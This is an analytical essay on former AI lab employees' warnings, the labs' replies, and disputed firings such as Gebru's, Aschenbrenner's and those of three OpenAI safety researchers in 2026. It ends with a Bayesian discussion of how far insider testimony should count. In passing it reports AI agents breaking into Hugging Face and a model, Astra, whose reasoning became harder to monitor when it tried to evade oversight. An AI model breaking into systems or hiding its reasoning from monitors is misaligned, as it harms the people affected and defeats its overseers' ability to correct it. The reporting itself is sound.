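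Hitzig's concern overlaps with one of Kokotajlo's, that a chatbot with 100 million American users could secretly promote its owners' favourite candidate. She fears similar manipulation on behalf of advertisers, which Plan A would probably not prevent. The plan would make training public but leave conversations with customers as private as they are today, and a company could choose which advertisements to show during those conversations without retraining its model.

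Much of this dispute is about priorities rather than incompatible policies, since legislators could adopt both Hitzig's data rules and Kokotajlo's training rules. The disagreement about goals is harder to settle because no law could satisfy both sides. Kokotajlo wants to build superintelligence eventually. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, and under Plan A he expects the world economy to double every year at some points in the 2030s, with far more data centres than now. Gebru objects to the data centres and wants researchers to give up on general-purpose systems, while Mitchell would stop developers from building fully autonomous agents.

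Gebru's case for regulating present harms does not depend on her doubts that AI will cause human extinction. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 can still want a rule against chatbots that exploit sick people. To establish a conflict, Kokotajlo's supporters would have to show that such a rule takes political effort away from their own proposals, and he does not make that argument.

### Who should be able to stop a lab

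Aschenbrenner offered a useful test case in which alignment measurements on a new system look ambiguous. The people in charge could delay the next training run by three months to learn more, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Someone has to decide this week whether to delay.

Aschenbrenner's plan would leave the decision to a government official with access to the intelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for this, because the work will be "more like fighting a war" than years of careful evaluation. Speed is the best argument for his plan, but nobody outside the project could tell whether the official had decided well, or had even seen the alignment results.

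Under Brundage's plan, an auditor inside the lab would have seen the measurements and could report that managers were ignoring them, but could not stop the training run. The Decoder notes that without a legal mandate, pressure for audits might come from business customers and insurers. That could work for a product the lab wants to sell, but customers have no say over a model the lab uses only internally. Brundage does not propose auditors as a substitute for law, since he also discusses the weaknesses of California's and New York's AI statutes in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, with Rozenshtein.

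Kokotajlo would have the measurements published as the lab produces them. He thinks relying on a regulator alone is risky because its staff is small and may lack expertise, and companies may capture it. If everyone can see the training, outside scientists can raise the alarm, and a regulator can't as easily punish one company and spare another that does the same thing. A government would still have to enforce the rules.

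The US government has already shown it can stop a lab. In June 2026, according to The Next Web, the White House invoked national security authority to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. It is therefore more practical to ask what evidence governments should need before using this power than whether they should have it. Auditors could supply that evidence. Auditors and governments would conflict mainly if the government took over the research and made it secret.

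Turner's experience is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. Turner resigned over the Pentagon's demands and wants independent auditors, binding contracts and "review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved", followed eventually by legislation. Aschenbrenner compared his project's likely relationship with the Pentagon to Boeing's, which would make the Pentagon the customer for the strongest models. He could answer that elected governments, rather than Google's researchers, should decide how the military uses AI. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't protect the public if the law permits mass surveillance.

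### Agreement that weakens in the details

Nearly all of these former employees want labs to disclose more, staff to be free to raise concerns, and outsiders to check the labs' work, but they mean quite different things by each.

On disclosure, Kokotajlo wants labs to publish their training methods. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with Steven Adler, Girish Sastry and others, proposes giving auditors deep access to information that stays confidential. Aschenbrenner wants labs to keep far more secrets than they do now. He could support giving the government more information, but journalists and outside researchers still wouldn't get it.

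Aschenbrenner's plan for a national AI project conflicts even more with protections for speech. Kokotajlo and other signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter asked for freedom to take their concerns to the public. Aschenbrenner expects researchers on the national project to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". Someone who left that project would probably need official permission to publish an essay like "Situational Awareness".

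Depending on which former employee is proposing them, outside checks could come from accounting firms, Chinese inspectors, a review body or a congressional committee. Aschenbrenner would accept a congressional committee but surely not Chinese inspectors, and Kokotajlo's plan would fail without those inspectors.

Calls to slow down are similarly vague. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, Coxon welcomed it as a substantial step towards "some sort of slowdown" among developers, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). He gave no length or stopping point in the quoted remarks. Kokotajlo's slowdown lasts about ten years and includes several pauses. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the lab employees behind July's letter on pacing AI, told Fortune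 (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and warned that slowing AI could delay benefits such as faster economic growth.

Most of the eight could probably support a law that makes labs publish their safety tests, protects staff who report dangers to officials, and lets a qualified outsider see some confidential evidence. They would disagree about what to do if the outsider found something alarming.

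### Former staff who defend the labs or oppose regulation

Some former employees speak well of the companies they left. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over its alignment work after Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, and moved to Anthropic that August. He wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". Leike had complained that his team struggled to get computing power. Both men had first-hand knowledge, and both could be right if OpenAI gave alignment research more support after Leike's resignation embarrassed it.

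Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, published his reflections in July 2025, shortly after leaving the company. He thought outsiders underestimated how much safety work OpenAI did. By his account, most of it concerned practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons rather than an intelligence explosion. Although his account was friendly to OpenAI, he also said the company should publish more of this work, which supports the case for disclosure.

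Other former staff oppose the kind of regulation that Kokotajlo wants. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group and left long before ChatGPT's release, campaigned against California's SB 1047. Ng argued that safety depends on how people apply a technology. He gave the example of an electric motor, which can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and said it makes little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the French AI company Mistral, similarly lobbied in 2023 for the European Union to regulate uses of AI rather than general-purpose models. Mensch had a commercial interest, since Mistral sells such models.

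Their argument works better for a model that waits for instructions than for an agent that acts on its own. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not yet a product, so a law that covered only applications might have missed them. Ng and Gebru both think it is much easier to judge the safety of a system with a defined use, but Ng concludes that governments should not regulate general-purpose models, while Gebru concludes that companies should stop building them.

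## How the companies answer former employees

Labs have answered former employees by disputing the facts, arguing against the proposed policy, criticising the critic's conduct, or questioning the critic's motives and allies. Many statements combine several of these responses, not all of which bear on whether the critic's claim is true.

| What the company answers | Example | When it bears on the truth of the claim |
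|---|---|---|
| The facts | Microsoft's denial in June 2024 that it had tested GPT-4 in India | Always |
| The policy | OpenAI's argument that Congress, rather than California, should regulate frontier AI | Hardly ever, since someone can describe a problem correctly and propose a bad remedy |
| The critic's conduct | Google's complaint that Timnit Gebru's paper missed an internal deadline | When the conduct was dishonest, or affected the evidence itself |
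| The critic's motives and allies | OpenAI's remark that some signatories of the 2025 brief worked at Anthropic | When listeners have only the critic's word |

Mira Murati runs a company that competes with OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution about her account of private conversations with Sam Altman. Steven Adler's motives hardly matter when he compares two public documents, because anyone can make the same comparison.

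Accusing a critic of leaking can also backfire, because a company that fires someone for passing on confidential information normally confirms that the information was real.

### Google and Gebru's paper

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account of Gebru's exit in an email to staff in December 2020. He wrote that reviewers had received the "Stochastic Parrots" paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said the reviewers then decided that it "ignored too much relevant research". By his account, the paper discussed the energy use and bias of large models but left out later work on improving efficiency and reducing bias.

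Gebru had asked who the reviewers were and exactly what they had said. Dean wrote that she had threatened to leave if Google refused, so the company accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had offered to agree on a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google instead ended her employment at once, citing an email to colleagues in which she had criticised its diversity efforts. These accounts are easier to reconcile than the words "fired" and "resigned" suggest, because Gebru gave Google an ultimatum and Google then decided when she would leave.

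Dean's point about energy addressed the facts and was partly right. A 2021 study he co-wrote found that the paper's best-known carbon figure was 88 times too high. But authors can normally add missing citations, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

His point about the deadline was weaker. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Members of Gebru's team said internal data showed that almost half of all papers went to review with a day's notice or less. If so, Google was enforcing a rule that it usually ignored. Either way, the deadline has no bearing on whether language models are biased.

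Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at the company, but not for the departure itself. In February 2021 Dean announced changes to how Google handled research reviews and sensitive departures, but the company kept the findings of its internal inquiry private. Google fired Margaret Mitchell the same day, accusing her of removing confidential documents and colleagues' private data. She had reportedly been using a script to search her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

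### OpenAI and Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* attributes this to a report in *The Information*, which also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever. Readers could see the firing as part of the fight over Altman's removal, even if it was unrelated.

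Aschenbrenner gave his own version in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had sent it to some of the directors after a serious incident. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quotes him as saying that the directors apparently "hassled leadership about security". He said the human resources department gave him an official warning. When OpenAI dismissed him months later, he said, managers told him that the memo was the reason it was "a firing and not a warning".

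The immediate cause of his firing was a different document, on preparedness, safety and security, which he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He said that sharing drafts like this was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed anything sensitive. He also said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* that if this was true, OpenAI had gone on "a highly unsuccessful fishing expedition" for a reason to fire him.

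OpenAI contradicted him in a July statement to *The New York Times*. A spokeswoman said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. She said the company had dealt with the incident in question and reported it to its board before he joined.

The two sides disagree about what managers told Aschenbrenner when they fired him, and one account must be wrong or badly misleading. The written warning and the notes of the dismissal meeting could probably settle the disagreement, but neither is public. William Saunders's later testimony about security holes suggests that the security concerns in Aschenbrenner's memo were serious, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI fired him.

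### Replies to the letters of 2024

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", Sam Altman first replied, "he's right we have a lot more to do". Altman and Greg Brockman then defended the company's record at greater length. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) covers this period.

The company was less forthcoming about the "Right to Warn" letter in June. It said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and a new safety committee led by its directors. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the signatories' complaint that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". An internal hotline and committee may be useful, but they don't address that complaint.

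Microsoft denied Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing in India but later reversed itself, as Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, noted in a letter to Altman that August. By the time Rosie Campbell described the same episode to a jury in 2026, Microsoft had already admitted it. Anyone who believed the first denial would have judged Kokotajlo unreliable on the one point that outsiders could check.

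According to CapEdge, a financial website, Altman also restated two commitments on X that summer, writing that OpenAI had dropped its old exit terms and that 20% of its computing resources would go to safety. OpenAI had originally promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 to Leike and Sutskever's superalignment team, for work on controlling superintelligence. But by August 2024 that team no longer existed, and the promise covered anything OpenAI chose to count as safety work, across the whole company.

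OpenAI's arguments against SB 1047 were mostly about policy. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that the federal government should set rules for frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving away.

Saunders and Kokotajlo accused Altman, their former boss, of calling for regulation and opposing it when it arrived. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position". The reply was partly fair, because someone can support federal rules and oppose a state bill without hypocrisy. But the reported statement did not address the safety lapses that the two men had listed. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was also less convincing because Congress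 was not close to passing any, and it still hasn't passed them.

### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025 OpenAI used its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit to investigate its critics' allies. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported the most prominent complaint, from Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate the bill's supporters.

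Kwon replied publicly that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was backing the group. He added that sheriff's deputies often deliver subpoenas and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

OpenAI had reason to ask Encode some questions, because the judge would have wanted to know if Musk had paid for its brief. But a request limited to Musk's money and messages would have been enough to find out. Encode's discussions with legislators about a whistleblower bill had very little to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed a donor.

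Kwon's explanation is less convincing for the other recipients. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas, including the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had not filed a brief in the case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. A former employee who had talked to Johnston in confidence would have had good reason to worry about the request, whatever OpenAI's lawyers intended.

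OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence that Musk funded or directed either group. Such evidence would not have changed the strength of the former employees' arguments about the nonprofit's legal duties. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas. "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career," he wrote, "this doesn't seem great."

### The dismissals of October 2026

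On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's initial explanation that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Press reports said they had allegedly shared it with an outside safety organisation. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If outsiders received those details, OpenAI had a real security problem.

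The three replied on 8 October in a four-page letter to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies, among them its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In it, they denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article on 1 September about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's new Astra model. They also denied any improper dealings with METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in.

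Each of them also described the dismissal in a post on X:

- Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, said managers had told him orally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
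- Balesni, whose work included OpenAI's commitments to keep its models easy to monitor, said the company had fired them all for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI repeated the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also quotes a slightly stronger version of its denial that the firings "were about safety concerns or speaking out", which states flatly that they were not. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not connect the firings with METR or Hugging Face.

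The posts and the company's statements conflict less than their tone suggests. OpenAI told the *Journal* that the violations concerned "accessing" information as well as handling it, which fits the accusation Wang described. Neither side seems to dispute that she had access to the executive's messages. The main question is whether she opened them after she no longer needed to for recruiting. OpenAI's access logs could show whether she did, and the request to the IT staff should have left a record too.

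METR has copies of whatever Korbak sent it, so it should also be possible to check his case. Talking to METR was plainly part of his job, but he could still have sent it something he was not authorised to share.

Balesni's case resembles Aschenbrenner's. Chan reports that the researchers' letter described Balesni taking care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". The researchers therefore accept that Balesni shared some material, and the dispute is over whether it still contained anything sensitive. OpenAI could resolve this by describing the material in general terms. An employer can have good legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, but OpenAI publicly accused three named people of misconduct without giving them anything specific to rebut.

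### The argument over monitoring Astra

The three had been involved in a technical disagreement that mattered a great deal to OpenAI's management. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI disclosed at Astra's launch that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. Later reports suggested that the company might have deliberately made some of the model's output less visible to improve its abilities. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (The Next Web, 2026).

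In July 2025 about forty researchers from several labs and nonprofits had published a paper urging developers to preserve this kind of monitoring. Korbak and Balesni were its first two authors. Pachocki and Wang also signed it, as did Beth Barnes of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, then of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. So Korbak, Balesni and Wang had worked openly on this subject with the outsiders they later talked to, as had Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

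This makes it plausible that managers saw the researchers as a nuisance, but it doesn't show that OpenAI fired them for that. A company can want to get rid of a critic and also catch the critic breaking a rule. Investigators also tend to find more violations among the people they choose to investigate.

### Personal phones and Signal messages

Later in October the *Journal* gave a much more detailed account, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). The main allegation, as Constantin (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, is that OpenAI fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

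A company with secrets worth billions of dollars has reason to worry when its safety staff send an outsider messages that disappear. But many people who work on security routinely use disappearing messages, and the setting doesn't show what they wrote. If the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak. Greenblatt could describe the conversations, but he is sympathetic to the researchers.

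OpenAI had also invited in Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research. Nolan reports that the company gave Redwood and METR six days of access after the Hugging Face break-in, and was criticised for allowing so little. Staff who see outsiders given access may be unsure which contact with them is authorised. That uncertainty would excuse an honest mistake about what is allowed, but not giving infrastructure details to someone who had no need for them.

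### The letter from twenty House Democrats

Representative Greg Casar of Texas called the firings "outrageous" within days, writing that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI had treated it as grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

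The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". They meant this as support, but they were accepting the company's version of events. If the researchers are right, they disclosed nothing confidential and were ordinary employees doing their jobs. The word "whistleblowers" also suggests legal protection, which disclosures to private groups don't have. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, thought such disclosures probably shouldn't be protected, though he withheld judgement on whether the firings were right.

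In the letter, the lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On 10 August, Congressman Greg Casar had already asked OpenAI about the break-in. The company's reply of 31 August did not mention these warnings. According to Casar's follow-up letter, it pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports and the assessments by METR and Redwood Research. In a press release, Casar's office called the company's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning" and gave it until 15 September to answer again.

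OpenAI had apparently not published a reply to the October letter by early December, and the signatories, who belonged to the House minority, could not subpoena one. On the day of the letter, the company announced that in a replay of the events, its new monitoring tools had flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This result was relevant to the employees' earlier warnings because it implied that better monitoring could have caught the agents in time. But a replay is an easy test, because the people who built the tools knew what had happened.

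### Claims that companies leave unanswered

Google does not appear to have publicly answered Alex Turner's account of the Pentagon contract in any detail. It could have confirmed or denied that Demis Hassabis asked two policy executives to evaluate Turner's proposal, and explained why Turner heard nothing more. Its silence makes Turner's dates and quotations somewhat more credible, because the messages he describes are in Google's own systems and the company could easily correct any errors. The silence is only weak evidence of whether anyone deliberately let the review lapse, because companies rarely explain how they make decisions about military customers.

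OpenAI has been similarly quiet about some of the broader complaints. In Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. That is much weaker evidence than leaving a letter with specific questions unanswered, because a claim like this is hard to answer in a sentence even if it is false, and a reporter's deadline may be short.

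### Attacks from investors and political groups

People outside the labs have often criticized former employees more harshly than the labs have, mostly by questioning their motives. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has backed OpenAI, argued in a 2023 essay that some AI critics were sincere believers while others stood to profit from regulation. When Jack Clark, the former OpenAI policy director who co-founded Anthropic, wrote about his fear of AI in October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic might well benefit from some regulations, so legislators have reason to read its proposals carefully, but that isn't evidence that Clark's description of the technology is wrong.

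A lab is harder to separate from a campaign its leaders fund than from what its investors write. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation. The group chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. Brockman gave in a personal capacity, and no one has shown that OpenAI set the group's strategy. But an employee deciding whether to testify for such a bill would probably notice that Brockman was funding its opponents.

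### Effects on policies and on other staff

In these answers, no company has publicly refuted a former employee's main factual claim. Google came closest with its criticism of the energy figures. In several other cases, the company has records that could prove the critic wrong but has not released them, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security or employees' privacy. What Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say about their dismissals has therefore been neither proven nor refuted.

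Companies have been more willing to change procedures than to reverse decisions about people. OpenAI dropped its exit terms, and in October 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns, which few other labs had done. Google changed how it managed research reviews and departures. No lab is known to have rehired anyone it fired in these disputes.

How far the firings have discouraged other staff from speaking is hard to tell, because people who decide to stay quiet don't usually say so. In late 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked some authors to "strike a positive tone". That is direct evidence of pressure on research, though the extra review began before Gebru left. The evidence about OpenAI in 2026 comes mainly from the three researchers, who wrote that the company's messages about their firing had made former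 colleagues "afraid to speak". They knew those colleagues well, but they also had an interest in showing that their dismissal had done wider damage. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what outside auditors could see.

Some evidence points the other way. Achiam criticised the subpoenas under his own name, Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon's warning while still at Anthropic, and more than 1,100 employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI. But all of this happened before OpenAI fired the three. The labs could measure the effect better than anyone by comparing how many staff raised concerns internally before and after October, and how many of them gave their names.

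## How much insider status adds to a claim

Most of these disputes remain unresolved, so outsiders have to judge the person as well as the claim. It helps to know what having worked at a frontier lab adds to a claim.

### Access, competence, sincerity and independence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a version of this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), in which a novice hears two experts disagree about something the novice can't assess directly. He thought the novice could still look at how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, what credentials each has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right.

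He suggested that track records might be the most useful of these, because some specialist claims eventually become easy to check. Only an expert can calculate the date of a solar eclipse decades ahead, but anyone can go outside that day and see whether it happens.

Goldman was writing about experts, who mostly work from evidence that other experts share. Former lab employees are often witnesses too, so it also matters what they were in a position to see. That gives four things to check:

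- Access: could this person have seen what they describe?
- Competence: could they understand it, or forecast what would follow from it?
- Sincerity: do they believe what they are saying?
- Independence: does their view rest on anything that other people's statements don't already cover?

Someone can have access, technical competence, sincerity or independence without having the others. Sofia Liguori, for example, was presumably sincere about Google's military contracts but had no special access to them. A job at a lab is good evidence of access to whatever the person worked on and some evidence of technical competence, but it is no evidence of sincerity. It may even reduce independence, because colleagues read the same internal messages and discuss the same fears.

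Economists study sincerity through the theory of signalling. In "Job Market Signaling" (1973), Michael Spence showed that an act reveals a hidden quality only if it is harder for people who lack that quality. In his model, employers can use education to identify productive workers even if it teaches the workers nothing, as long as productive workers find it easier to obtain than others do.

Giving up company shares can work as a signal in the same way. People who don't believe their own warning have less reason to give up the shares, because they would lose the money for nothing. The signal is weaker if the person expects fame or a job in advocacy to make up for the loss. Even a strong signal shows only that the person believes the warning, which can still be wrong.

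### What someone saw and what someone expects

When former employees describe what they saw happen, the value of their claims depends mainly on their access. Rosie Campbell's testimony about the early release of GPT-4 in India was such a claim, and company records could confirm or contradict it. Predictions depend instead on forecasting skill, which nobody has to demonstrate to get a research job. Lab staff see models before release, so they may have an advantage in predicting the next few months. Any such advantage shrinks for forecasts several years ahead, and the best-graded forecast by a former lab employee is Daniel Kokotajlo's from 2021, which he made before joining OpenAI.

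An insider who says "My colleagues believe this will happen" is reporting what colleagues believe, though the statement is easy to mistake for a forecast. The insider can report this with some authority even if the colleagues are wrong.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem shows how far a report should move someone's opinion. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab's safety process is equally likely to be deficient or sound, so the odds are 1 to 1. A former employee then reports that it is deficient. Suppose there was a 30% chance that this person would make the report if the process were deficient, and a 10% chance if it were sound. The report is three times as likely if the process is deficient, so the outsider triples the odds to 3 to 1. Each further independent report of the same quality triples them again.

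| What the outsider has heard | Odds that the process is deficient | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One report | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Twelve independent reports | 531,441 to 1 | Over 99.99% |
| One text with twelve signatures, where the other eleven signatories know nothing further | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One text with twelve signatures, where each of the other eleven adds a factor of 1.1 | About 8.6 to 1 | About 90% |

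Two reports of an event are independent here if, once we know whether the event happened, one report does not make the other more likely. Reports from two people on different teams who each saw managers skip a test are nearly independent, but reports from two people who heard about the skipped test from the same colleague are not.

Former employees of one company share friends, gossip and often a general view of AI risk, so their reports are never fully independent. Treating them as independent quickly produces absurd confidence, such as odds of 531,441 to 1 about a real lab.

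A shared text is a more extreme case, since people can sign a statement they agree with without having seen what it describes. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing, however many there are, because they would have agreed even if the guru had been wrong. The twelve former OpenAI employees who signed the 2025 amicus brief were not followers of this kind, and some had their own memories of how the company recruited them. But a joint brief merges those memories into one account, so twelve separately written declarations would have been much stronger evidence.

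The same reasoning applies to company statements. A lab will say its safeguards are strong whether or not they are, so the claim should barely change an outsider's view of them.

### Who speaks and who stays quiet

The threefold factor applies to a person picked without regard to what they would say, but outsiders usually hear from people who have decided to speak.

Suppose that 40 people leave the lab in a year, and that each independently has a 30% chance of complaining in public if the process is deficient and a 10% chance if it is sound. At least one complaint is then almost certain if the process is deficient, and still 98.5% likely if it is sound. Learning only that some former employee has complained is therefore very weak evidence that the process is deficient.

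An outsider can learn more from the number of complaints, since about twelve of the 40 would complain in the first case and about four in the second. In practice, outsiders seldom know how many people left or why the others are silent. Contracts and fear keep some critics quiet. Satisfied leavers rarely have a reason to write about a safety process that worked, and Calvin French-Owen's friendly account of OpenAI is one of the few exceptions. These effects push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

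A legislature could avoid much of this by confidentially questioning a random sample of employees who recently left. The New York City Council instead subpoenaed two people who were already public critics.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

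Coxon's posts combined several kinds of claim, which the table separates. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes what Coxon wrote about each company. *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces some of the posts about the technology.

| Coxon's claim | Type of claim | How well placed he was | What current employees said |
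|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" | Impression of colleagues | Well placed, after most of three years there | Two OpenAI safety staff agreed that labs should slow down, which is a different point |
| Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race" | Impression of colleagues | Less well placed, after a few months | Samuel Marks said commercial pressure and fear of competitors keep companies building |
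| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Report of others' beliefs | Well placed for people he worked with | Evan Hubinger and Marks confirmed the belief, with different time limits |
| Executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press | Observation | Placed to hear some of them in private | Marks said that more senior employees are generally more worried |
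| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Prediction | Little better than other researchers | Nobody can confirm it yet |

Coxon's most serious charge, that neither company was acting responsibly, is an overall judgement. When Axios' *Scoop* asked about it, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". The Next Web pointed out that he had not called either company's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under.

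Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic's safety process was already failing, because he didn't say he had seen it fail. His later testimony that staff had stopped checking AI-written code carefully was more useful on that point, though far fewer people heard it.

### What Coxon gave up and what he kept

Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any shares vest. Coxon told Axios that he had been there for four months and was leaving with no shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

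Other accounts give him even less time there. paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, which would mean about two months, and mentions critics who put it at six weeks. A shorter stay would mean that he knew less about Anthropic and was further from receiving the shares he gave up.

Nobody has published the size of Coxon's grant. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion, so even a small grant might have been worth a lot. Still, Coxon hadn't yet earned the shares he gave up. Kokotajlo made a harder choice, because he had expected to lose shares he already owned.

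Coxon kept his OpenAI equity, which in principle gave him a reason to damage Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. But he criticised both companies and suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models, which would lower OpenAI's value too. His shares therefore make him a little more credible, as Todor Markov's did in the Musk case.

Coxon's early departure is, by Spence's test, good evidence against the popular suspicion that the warning was a disguised advertisement for Anthropic's technology. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that Coxon had always intended to become an advocate.

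Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on building AGI, makes the second case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He points to a fellowship that Coxon held in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. He also cites a 2022 scholarship from a foundation that is a major funder of effective altruism, though he calls the exact amount "online gossip". Coxon has since told *TIME* that he hopes to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Goertzel concludes that Coxon already feared AGI before he worked on it, and that this fear shaped how he saw the labs.

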